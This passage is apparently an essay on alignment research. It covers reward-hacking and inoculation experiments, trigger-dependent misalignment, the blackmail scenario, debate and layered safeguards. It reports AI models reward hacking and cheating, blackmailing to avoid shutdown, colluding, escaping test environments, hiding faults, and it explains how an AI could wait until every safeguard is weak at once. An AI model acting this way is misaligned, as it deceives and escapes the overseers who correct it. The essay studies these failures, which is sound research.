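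If the account is right, forbidding cheating while still rewarding it should make models more misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov tried this, warning models that cheating was profoundly unsafe and the mark of a broken model. The reward dropped briefly and then recovered, and the models' misalignment scores hardly changed. Yudelson and Ivanov read the models' reasoning and found no mention of the warnings. This result is only weak evidence against the account, because these models hadn't become misaligned without the warnings either.

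In a more revealing test, Jose and Stastny examined whether a developer could teach a model beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable, instead of having to keep permission in the prompt throughout training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. In every behavioural test, the model acted as if it believed this, speaking well of reward hacking, defending the view in debate and approving of examples of its own cheating.

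After it learned to cheat, this model was more misaligned than one that had read no documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, and the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, its runs would have the four highest of the nine scores only once in 126 times. Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened the association between cheating and misalignment that they were supposed to break. Permission in the prompt still worked in the same setting, so two ways of conveying nearly the same message had opposite effects, which would have been hard to predict without running the experiment.

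### What inoculation can hide

A fault that no longer shows up in ordinary tests may still be there. Dubiński and colleagues demonstrated this with 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, each harmless by itself, such as one naming Wagner as a favourite composer. A model trained on these mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples gives its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asks for a certain answer format.

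Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs. But when the researchers gave the instruction again after training, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Some also did so often when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could have the same effect. Inoculation had made the fault depend on a trigger, and the trigger was unexpectedly broad. A differently worded inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger.

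The same happens with more conventional remedies, such as diluting the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. The educational insecure code, the original control, had also seemed harmless, partly because nobody had tested it with questions framed like the classroom requests in its training data. When asked such questions, GPT-4.1 models trained on the code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time.

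Anthropic's models learn from their own attempts and reason before they answer, and these differences from the experiments probably help. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions instead of another model's, the rate of misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. In a separate experiment, keeping the reasoning in the training examples cut that rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Neither change eliminated the misalignment, and the researchers didn't test full reinforcement learning.

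Inoculation has practical limits too. Developers have to know what the fault is before they can write an instruction that asks for it. The wording can matter. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" lost much of the benefit. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more willing to misbehave when asked. A model that already has safety training may refuse the instruction, which may be why *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the fault.

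### What a staged failure can establish

Experiments like these measure how often a failure occurs under stated conditions, and they let researchers test a remedy against a fault they know is there. For testing remedies, the fault doesn't have to arise naturally. Anthropic had four teams investigate a model that it had trained to exploit flaws in a reward system and to hide that it was doing so. Because the organisers knew the answer, they could tell which methods of investigation worked. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a copy for others to practise on. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used four kinds of model organism to test whether a training method strengthens faults or suppresses them.

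Once people can measure a fault, they can automate the search for a remedy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents found training methods that reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen. The agents' best methods did better than experienced researchers' proposals on the seven faults for which there were such proposals, although the agents could revise their methods and the researchers couldn't. The success depended on good measurements, which would miss a fault that appears only with an unknown trigger.

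A model organism can't show how likely its fault is to arise when nobody is trying to produce it, so researchers have to test ordinary models to measure how often they cheat. Even findings about the fault itself may not carry over from one organism to another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes how a correction to a model's internal activity, derived from a model trained on insecure code, made a model trained on bad medical advice worse. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that the results of looking inside such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. It recommends checking that an organism is realistic before drawing conclusions from it.

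The most sustained criticism of the field, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and people were thrilled when she saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

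They see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In a famous story about GPT-4, the model deceived a worker hired online into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated the browser. They also object to contrived scenarios, such as one Anthropic published in which a model could blackmail an employee to protect its goal. The scenario closed off other ways of achieving the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

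How much it matters that a scenario is contrived depends on what the researchers want to know. A single contrived case refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anyone, just as one counterexample is enough for Christiano to reject an algorithm. Without a control, though, the case is almost worthless for estimating how often models blackmail people, because anyone can get a model to do nearly anything by arranging the instructions. Betley's secure code and the UK institute's training runs without cheats are the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues were asking for. The blackmail scenario was a stress test, so it's a mistake to read it as a forecast of how often models will blackmail people.

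The criticism of wording is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers are too quick to describe models as wanting things or knowing that they are scheming. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. Defenders of the wording reply that the character is what matters, because users deal mainly with the character a model plays by default, and describing its aims may be the best way to predict what it will do. Deception is also hard to define without mentioning what the deceiver believes. These are good reasons to use such words, but not to use them without tests, and the tests can mislead. Jose and Stastny's model passed every test of believing that reward hacking was fine, but the belief didn't affect its later training as they had hoped.

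### The risk of making faulty models

Some people object to making any misaligned models, because one might escape. They compare it to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The comparison fails in one respect, because a new pathogen might never exist unless somebody makes it in a laboratory, whereas companies may produce misaligned AI by accident if the usual worries about AI are right.

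Christiano has argued that the risks of creating misalignment in the laboratory are small and that "the cost-benefit analysis is a slam dunk". In his view, doing so often adds no risk, and institutions can hardly have a credible plan for alignment without it. He accepts that someone could consistently disagree if they believed both that misalignment is very unlikely to appear unless people create it and that a small amount of it in a laboratory could cause a global catastrophe. They could also disagree if they thought such experiments had little chance of helping.

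Christiano is probably right about the experiments described here. Most used models that were already public or far weaker than the best ones, and a version of GPT-4o that recommends poisoned fish is not going to seize control. His answer is less reassuring for the strongest models, because he gave it well before 2026, when models broke out of test environments that their developers had expected to hold them. An experimenter can reduce the danger by training a harmless stand-in for the fault. For example, to find out whether reviewers would catch an AI that hides a way to seize control in its code, it is enough to train one that hides a bug that deletes a particular file.

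## When does a broken plan prove less than it seems?

A failure staged in the laboratory or a counterexample on paper shows that a plan can go wrong. People often conclude from this that the plan will fail in practice or that nobody could repair it, but both conclusions need more evidence.

### Possible failures and likely ones

Turner wanted experiments to settle whether agents seek reward, but he also objects to the builder/breaker game more generally. In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he argues that it encourages people to treat one speculative danger after another as if it were certain. After several rounds, he says, they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may have moved away from the best options.

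He thinks the timing of the decision matters. If people had to choose a plan tomorrow, they should add up the chances of failure as they now see them. But researchers choosing what to study next can often reduce their uncertainty, so a large doubt about an idea may be a reason to work on it.

Demski answers that the builder is allowed to argue back. Suppose a plan works if at least one of several coins lands heads, and the breaker points out that they might all land tails. The builder should then estimate the chance of that. With ten coins it is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if failure would kill everyone. With a billion coins it is negligible. If the objection depends on something testable, the builder should test it next.

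An unlikely counterexample can still be bad news if there are many others like it. Suppose a breaker could describe 500 such failures, each independent and with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

Turner agreed that a game played this way could be productive, and said he was criticising the process as he remembered people practising it. Demski admitted to a bias against experiments, because he doesn't see how to apply results from today's models with much confidence to far more capable ones. He compared this to working out what lies over the next hill by looking only at the near side.

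Demski's version of the method answers Turner's objection in principle, but it depends on people being willing to return to options they dropped. He describes the game as a search in which, if the other options turn out worse, people go back to one they had passed over. They can do that only if they remember that they dropped it because of a doubt, not because somebody had shown it to be hopeless.

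### When every patch leaves a hole

A common way of explaining AI risk treats the AI as an evil genie. A newcomer suggests telling it to make as many paperclips as possible without displeasing anyone, and a sceptic replies that the AI would inject everyone with a drug that makes them happy. The newcomer forbids injections, so the sceptic says the AI would release knockout gas instead. After a few more rounds they give up and conclude that no set of rules would be safe.

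Critics have pointed out that this argument assumes the risk stays high however many rules people add. If the risk falls from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, the exchange looks more like debugging a program. Rules can also make a task much harder, as when someone who might finish a marathon after training is required to run it in under two hours with broken legs.

Simple rules may also work better together than separately. Suppose the AI must make at most a million paperclips within a year, for under $10,000, without causing any deaths. It then has little to gain from conquering the world, little time to do it, and almost no chance of doing it without accidentally killing someone. A sceptic can probably still find a loophole, but exploiting it will be far harder than using the knockout gas.

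The usual reply is that a strong optimiser will find that loophole too, which is more convincing the stronger the optimiser is. If a set of rules has 20 loopholes and an AI has an independent 2% chance of being able to exploit each one, closing 15 of them cuts the risk of a disaster from 33% to 10%. If the chance is 90%, the same work cuts the risk only from practically 100% to 99.999%. So patching can be well worth doing for the weaker system and nearly pointless for the stronger one. Since weaker systems usually come first, patches may protect people for a while, but a good record with those systems gives little assurance about stronger ones.

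The rules also have drawbacks. An AI that considers only the next minute is unlikely to plan a conquest, but it also can't plan anything else that takes longer. The ban on causing deaths needs a definition of "causing". A factory's deliveries affect the traffic, and over a year somebody may die in an accident that would not otherwise have happened. If that counts, the AI can hardly do anything, and the result is close to an incinerator plan. If it doesn't count, someone has to specify which deaths do. The designers also still have to make the AI follow the rules rather than, for example, hack the clock that enforces its deadline.

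Some patches make a problem worse by hiding it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the researcher John Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have just as much trouble. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training favours the kind they rate highly. Wentworth thinks this hides problems too, because it fixes some faults and makes the rest harder to see. Other faults go unnoticed because the test is too short. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and the harm it did to people became clear only after decades of use.

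Wentworth concludes that researchers should mostly study worlds in which trial and error fails, because people will probably survive anyway in the worlds where it works. This is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but it isn't evidence that trial and error will fail. Someone who reads only the resulting research could easily mistake it for such evidence.

The record so far is fairly encouraging. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) points out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, without discovering a key solution to alignment. The essay replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that this process has to end. According to the book, engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to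 kill everyone, and the ideas then have to work the first time on an AI that could.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many stages at which, like Microsoft, it would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. These AIs would resist control in some circumstances and not others, and people could learn from the failures. This is plausible as long as people notice the failures. The incidents of 2026 did limited damage and gave developers a chance to respond, but OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of its models was colluding.

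### Three safeguards that each fail 30% of the time

A safeguard that isn't good enough alone may still be worth having as one of several. Suppose a developer uses three, each of which fails 30% of the time, and a disaster happens only if all three fail at once. If the failures are independent, the risk is

$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

or 2.7%. If the safeguards always fail together, the risk is 30%, and the second and third add nothing.

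Most of the benefit can disappear even when the failures only partly coincide. Say that 20% of the time the AI is too clever for its supervisors, and this defeats all three safeguards. For each to fail 30% of the time overall, it must also fail in 12.5% of the remaining cases. If those other failures are independent, the total risk is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^3 \approx 0.202$$

which is much closer to 30% than to 2.7%.

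Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for this kind of overlap among seven alignment techniques. One is human feedback, and another is LawZero's Scientist AI. The other five are:

- AI feedback, in which a model rates outputs according to written principles;
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model and hopes it will do better than its teacher;
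- debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that stand for concepts such as honesty;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined work, and repeats the process.

They then considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique. In this table, "yes" means that they judged the technique vulnerable.

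| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Deception early in training | AIs collude | Emergent misalignment | Checking work is as hard as doing it | Training generalises dangerously |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
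| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three techniques that are cheapest to adopt with today's training methods have nearly the same weaknesses. A developer who used all three would still have no protection against five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend studying whether developers can combine them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification also do well, but companies may not be willing to pay for them. The proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010 is an extreme example of this problem. It would be perfectly safe if everyone followed it, but too many people would have a reason not to.

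The table is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for measuring risk. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible, so two techniques with a "yes" in the same column might still fail on different occasions. The judgements come from argument rather than experiment, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. Some are also inconsistent, since Dung and Mai write that deception and collusion might affect iterated amplification, but their table lists neither as a problem for it.

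A safeguard that often fails can be more valuable than a more reliable one if its failures overlap less with those of the safeguards already in use. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3% chance.

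Arguments for safety can back each other up in a similar way. Demski imagines three arguments, each relying on a different pair of three assumptions, so one argument still holds if any single assumption is false. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, each argument has an 81% chance of holding, but there is a 97% chance that at least one does. He warns that people can inflate such figures by counting arguments that don't meet their own standards.

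All these calculations assume that failures are accidental. An AI trying to get past its safeguards could wait until all of them were weak at the same time, and their independence would then offer much less protection.

### Arguing with imaginary colleagues

Critics sometimes refute a plan that nobody holds. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares argued with imaginary versions of other researchers about what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and its alignment doesn't keep up. He warned that he might be "rounding" their proposals "to stupider versions of themselves". He had shown the dialogues to only a few of the people in them, because asking for comments had delayed the post.

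The imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests making AIs truthful and then asking them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI directed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. This is a good objection to the plan in the dialogue.

The real Cotton-Barratt replied in a comment that his work on truthful AI was not meant to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped it would help society deal better with hard problems and attract talented people who weren't otherwise thinking about alignment. He called using truthful AIs to help with alignment "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan". He was willing to be criticised for choosing not to work on the hard part, but not for missing the point.

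In another dialogue, an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt defends the search for a way to elicit a model's latent knowledge by saying that decoding whatever training has created doesn't seem "all that big an ask". But Christiano and colleagues, who posed the problem, had described a series of cases where the attempt fails. A reader who knew the project only from the dialogue would think its supporters had overlooked the difficulty they were working on.

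The discussion with Stuart Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman is different, because they asked Soares to quote them. They had trained image classifiers on pictures in which the expression on a face always matched the word written on it. When shown a smiling face with "SAD" written across it, the classifier should detect that either the expression or the word could explain its earlier labels, and prompt a person to say which one matters. Soares thought this worth doing but couldn't see how it would help with the sharp left turn. He may be right, but here readers can see what the two sides disagree about.

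His central criticism also holds up better than the dialogues. He asks whether a line of research would solve the hard problem if it achieved everything its supporters hoped for. By his count, at least nine of the approaches would not, because they assume the problem away or try to avoid it. People can apply this test without guessing how likely the research is to succeed, but they need an accurate account of what its supporters hope for.

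Soares praised the people doing the other work and wanted many more attempts, including ones he expected to fail. He said he might begin to like the odds if researchers were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches that would each solve the hard problem if they worked. If each had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

### Telling the AI to be good

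"Just tell the AI to be good" used to be a stock example of a naive plan. The standard objection assumed that the machine would follow the instruction literally, without understanding what people meant by it. That assumption no longer fits today's language models, which can discuss at length what people mean by "good" and which developers train on written descriptions of it.

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its current description of the character and values it wants its model to have. Askell and colleagues say the document plays a crucial role in training. An earlier version concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Nolan reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) that the company wanted to move beyond a simple list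 and teach Claude how to think.

The best evidence on whether this works comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for a remedy. The researchers first tried the obvious patch, training a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they used answers in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples showed good behaviour, so the improvement seems to have come from the added reasoning.

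They then tried examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These examples were much less like the test, but worked as well as the best direct training with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When they skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

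Another method comes closer to telling the AI to be good. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated documents about the constitution, along with stories in which AIs behave admirably. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it has read about AIs, much of it science fiction in which they behave badly. They don't know exactly which features of the new stories helped.

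Anthropic has used these methods, together with other changes, on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests. So a version of the naive plan is now useful, and a story about a machine that can't understand the instruction is not a good reason to dismiss it.

But a model can understand a principle without following it, and a good score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Wentworth's dashboard has the same problem, which is why Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, which suggests that it hadn't fully adopted the character in the documents.

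The method is also largely untested against rewards that contradict the principles. The benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at making the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages it. Some of Anthropic's training tasks rewarded password guessing, which supports their caution.

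Training a model on documents can backfire, as it did when Jose and Stastny used documents that said reward hacking was acceptable. Their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic's documents describe good conduct.

### Stories that no evidence could refute

People can keep repeating an old failure story after its assumptions have changed. Barnett and colleagues argue that nothing could make Yudkowsky and Soares give up theirs. Their book predicts that AIs trained by present methods will end up with alien preferences and, once they are powerful enough, kill everyone. It treats a friendly chatbot as weak evidence against this, because the chatbot's makers trained it to seem friendly.

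Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, so that people can test it without waiting for a dangerous superintelligence to appear. They add that the book's own examples, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, look more human than alien.

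The cookie comparison is weaker than it seems. People know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. Training also rewards a chatbot for looking friendly, while nobody has spent months rewarding the colleague for looking generous. The chatbot's friendliness is still evidence, but weaker than the same behaviour would be in a person.

One reader replied that logical arguments count as evidence too, since some dangers may not appear until AIs are very capable. If people can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, they have a reason to worry about later models that can carry it out, even if current models can't.

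This is a good defence of counterexamples. People can refute them without waiting for data, as Christiano did with his story about simulated atoms. But "everyone will die" is a forecast, and it needs more support than a possible case.

Defenders of the forecast sometimes point out that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it, as in the chess game against Magnus Carlsen. The example shows that such predictions can be reasonable, but it doesn't show that this one is, because the onlooker's confidence comes from Carlsen's record and there is no such record for superintelligent AIs.

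Predictions that come true can also prove less than they seem to. Another reader of the essay objected to crediting Yudkowsky's institute with foreseeing the faults of modern models, because researchers already knew about some of them. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew of such cases could have expected reward hacking without believing that AI would kill everyone.

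A result supports a theory only to the extent that the theory made it more likely than the alternative did. Suppose a pessimistic theory gives a model a 90% chance of behaving well in some test, and an optimistic one gives it 99%. If the model behaves badly, the result favours the pessimists by ten to one. If it behaves well, the result favours the optimists by only 1.1 to one. That is little, but it adds up. Fifty good results in independent tests would favour the optimists by

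$$1.1^{50} \approx 117$$

to one. Pessimists can't count the blackmail and cheating in their favour and then treat good behaviour as no evidence at all. Soares wrote in 2022 that he did not expect much more advance evidence than people already had. On that view today's models can't do much to refute his forecast, but they can't do much to confirm it either.

Optimists face the same difficulty. If both theories predict that today's chatbots will nearly always be friendly, another friendly conversation favours neither of them.

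## Which bad plans are worth studying, and who does the work?

Researchers could spend whole careers breaking plans that teach them nothing, so they need a way to choose which plans to study. Yudkowsky's rule is to ask about the hardest step first. In *Cat-Belling Problems*, he recalls a man on a 1990s mailing list who had designed a spaceship drive that supposedly worked without expelling anything behind it. Small weights ran around the inside of a cylinder, speeding up at the top and slowing down at the bottom, so that they moved faster on one side. The designer expected the extra force on that side to push the ship along.

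He had overlooked that the mechanism that speeds the weights up and slows them down pushes back on the ship just as hard. When people pointed this out, he said he had added "compensators" to stop the forces from cancelling, and that a spreadsheet showed a net push. He couldn't share the spreadsheet because the compensators were a trade secret.

We can tell that the spreadsheet contains a mistake without seeing it. In known physics, every interaction between two parts of a ship leaves their total momentum unchanged, so no combination of these interactions can change the ship's momentum. Yudkowsky thinks the inventor should have named the one step that breaks this rule. When someone starts by describing wheels and gears instead, he concludes that they probably haven't understood the difficulty.

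The essay's title comes from Aesop's fable about mice who plan to hang a bell on the cat, until an old mouse asks who will do it. In Yudkowsky's continuation, a young mouse answers with details about glow-in-the-dark paint for the collar. He sees the same evasion in plans to build more capable AIs first and then have them solve alignment. He compares these plans to a perpetual motion machine that the physicist Richard Feynman once checked for a would-be investor. Its builders had finished half the machine, and the impossible part was in the other half. For AI, the impossible-looking part is checking whether the AI's answers about alignment are honest and correct. (People can already do some of this. They could check the AI agents that reduced ten known faults in small models, because they had ways to measure those faults.)

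Complicated plans also make it easier for designers to fool themselves. Suppose someone tries 100 versions of a worthless design and estimates the value of each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking version will seem to be worth about 2.5. If complicated designs are harder to evaluate, the errors will be larger and the best-looking version will seem even better. Yudkowsky suspects that the inventor kept adding compensators until he made a bookkeeping error that gave him the answer he wanted.

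### A question about debate

At a conference in 2026, Yudkowsky put this kind of question to Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, about having AIs debate each other. His worry was that the human judges might all make the same mistakes. Suppose eleven judges vote on one step of an argument, and each independently has a probability $p$ of being right. The majority is right with probability

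$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}p^k(1-p)^{11-k}$$

which is about 92% when $p$ is 0.7. But if a misleading argument lowers $p$ to 0.3, the majority is right only about 8% of the time, and adding more judges makes this worse.

Yudkowsky asked what property the judges need that coin flips lack, other than being statistically unbiased. Irving called it a good question and said he might have to answer it later.

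The lack of an immediate answer is weak evidence against debate. One reader later argued that every approach to alignment, including research done without AI, needs somebody who can recognise a good plan. Someone who could work out a plan alone, given enough time, might be able to judge a debate about one much sooner. Yudkowsky replied that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be clever enough to fool him. Another reader pointed out that mathematicians mostly settle questions by argument, and do so successfully. That comparison is too favourable to debate, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a valid step. Yudkowsky's question was still useful, because researchers can measure how often judges make the same mistake on questions with known answers.

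### When the demand is unfair

Yudkowsky also warns against demanding an overly simple answer. He imagines the prosecutor at the Scopes trial, the 1925 case against a teacher of evolution, asking exactly when a monkey gave birth to a non-monkey. The correct answer involves many small changes, and the prosecutor would dismiss it as a complicated evasion.

A commenter called cousin_it suggested that people should be allowed to ask which step breaks the rule only if they can name an invariant, something every step leaves unchanged, such as the spaceship's momentum. Another reader thought this was too narrow, because entropy can rise, yet it still makes sense to ask where in a perpetual motion machine entropy falls. A third pointed out that the limit might rule out nothing. If "there is no bell on the cat" counts as an invariant, anybody can turn any unsolved problem into a challenge by restating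 it.

That objection shows that a fair challenge needs a reason to think that every step obeys the rule. Physics supplies one for momentum. In the fable, the old mouse says that hanging the bell takes five seconds and that the cat kills any mouse who comes near within half a second. His claim only summarises bitter experience, and as one commenter noted, a trap could attach the bell with no mouse present. Another reader replied in one sentence that the mice had belled the cat, but that ten of the eleven who tried had died. This plan is horrible, but it meets the stated difficulty, because ten mice at half a second each give the eleventh the five seconds it needs.

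### Mistakes in the right direction

*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022) is much more generous. Shimi wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal, yet he wants more people to work on nearly all of them. He borrows the idea of productive mistakes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". The two formulated a conjecture that later led to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

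Shimi also borrows a question from the investor Paul Graham, who hears a lame-sounding idea for a company and asks what great company it might grow into. Microsoft's first product, for example, was a programming language for the Altair, a computer for hobbyists, and it would have been easy to laugh at. Shimi reads alignment proposals in the same way. For instance, he doubts that the rearrangements of rewards in Turner's power-seeking theorems match how real agents get their goals, but he thinks the mathematics made that problem easier to see.

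One of Shimi's historical examples is Copernicus, whose sun-centred system didn't at first predict the planets' positions better than Ptolemy's. This is correct, but the rest of the story only partly supports him. Copernicus was right about the sun but kept the ancient assumption that planets move in combinations of circles. Johannes Kepler rejected a circular orbit for Mars because it disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon, and then found that the orbit was an ellipse. Copernicus's mistake became productive because Brahe's measurements were accurate enough to expose it.

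Alignment researchers have no such measurements of the future systems that worry them most, so they have to rely on counterexamples and experiments with weaker models. Shimi also takes his examples from ideas that people still remember, and nobody has counted the wrong ideas that led nowhere. He accepts that most weird proposals will be garbage. He wants many kinds of researchers to look for different kinds of evidence, because even a brilliant researcher learns less and less from a single approach.

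The two positions are closer than they first appear. Yudkowsky's old mouse ends by wondering whether someone could bell the cat while it sleeps. The plan is unfinished, since he doesn't know where the cat sleeps or whether it sleeps at all. He likes it because a sleeping cat might lower its head and keep still, which would deal with both parts of the difficulty, and because the new problems don't just repeat the old ones. Shimi would presumably call this plan a productive mistake.

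### Choosing what to break

Both of them could accept that a bad plan is worth studying when

- people can explain its failure simply;
- the same failure defeats many other plans;
- the obvious repairs don't remove it;
- it exposes an assumption that somebody can test.

The first three help find what Yudkowsky calls the central difficulty, and none of the four requires a plan that might work. Demski already asks for the second in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*.

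The plan to train an honest reporter for the diamond in the vault does well on all four counts. Its failure is easy to explain, threatens any method that depends on human ratings, and persisted after several attempted repairs. Researchers can also test when training favours honest answers. The AI box games do worse because their secrecy meant that no one else could explain the failure or try to repair it.

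A plan can be useful without meeting every condition. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) mentions the plan of doing nothing. That plan leaves nothing to repair, but like an incinerator plan, it shows why safety can't be the only standard. Hubinger therefore asks four questions about each serious proposal. Would people like a model that pursued the training objective? Would training produce such a model? Could a developer use this training method without losing its lead? Could the resulting AI do the work people want from it?

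### Lists of bad ideas

If the same failures keep recurring, a written list of them should save newcomers from repeating them. *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions* (Double, 2022) asked LessWrong readers to help compile one. Double worried about people reinventing failed ideas, but worried more about people who keep new ideas to themselves because they assume somebody has already refuted them.

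Double proposed the first plan, an AI that treats people as it would want a more powerful agent to treat it. Thomas Kwa, another user, suggested that Double look for ways the plan could fail. Double then noticed that an AI able to predict the thoughts of a cleverer agent would already have to be that clever.

Only one of the thread's 14 comments, Double's own on boxing, described an old idea and explained why it fails. The others mostly debated whether the list was worthwhile. One reader thought it would teach people about the problem, while another thought that anyone who didn't understand the problem's basic structure had no chance of solving it and should learn more before guessing. A third, ChristianKl, distinguished listing bad ideas from explaining why they are bad. The explanation is the valuable part, since a bare list doesn't help anyone judge an idea that isn't on it.

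Another suggestion was to make proposals pass a test before anyone takes them seriously. The physicist Sean Carroll asks people with new theories of the universe how much hydrogen and helium the early universe produced, because the standard theory already explains this very well. Hubinger's four questions could serve as a similar test for alignment plans, although they have no agreed numerical answers. Anyone compiling a list must also describe the plans fairly. Hubinger warned that his eleven plans were versions he had chosen for analysis, and that their supporters might not endorse them.

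LessWrong's thread for half-baked ideas, which had a lower bar for contributions, received 61 comments. One commenter proposed practising on animals by building an AI that could work out what a cat wants and be motivated to provide it. The commenter's own cat, for example, drinks only from the tap and prefers to drink in private. A reply joked that people might accidentally fill the universe with happy cats.

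The most organised attempt is AI-Plans.com, a site that collects alignment plans and criticisms of them. Its founder, Kabir Kumar, ran the first "critique-a-thon" in August 2023. *AI-Plans.com Critique-a-thon $300 Prize Fund Proposal* describes a ten-day event with 20 participants and, despite its title, $500 in prizes. Participants first listed ways plans can fail and matched them to particular plans. They then argued in pairs over whether each failure applied, swapping sides partway through.

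Kumar reported in *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans* that one such event had produced more than 40 critiques, and that the 11 that reached the final stage still needed judges. According to *AI-Plans.com*, the site held over 100 plans and over 150 critiques by January 2024, or about one and a half per plan.

The site scores each plan by the votes for critiques describing its strengths minus the votes for critiques describing its weaknesses. With so few critiques, a plan can rank above a better one because nobody has examined it closely.

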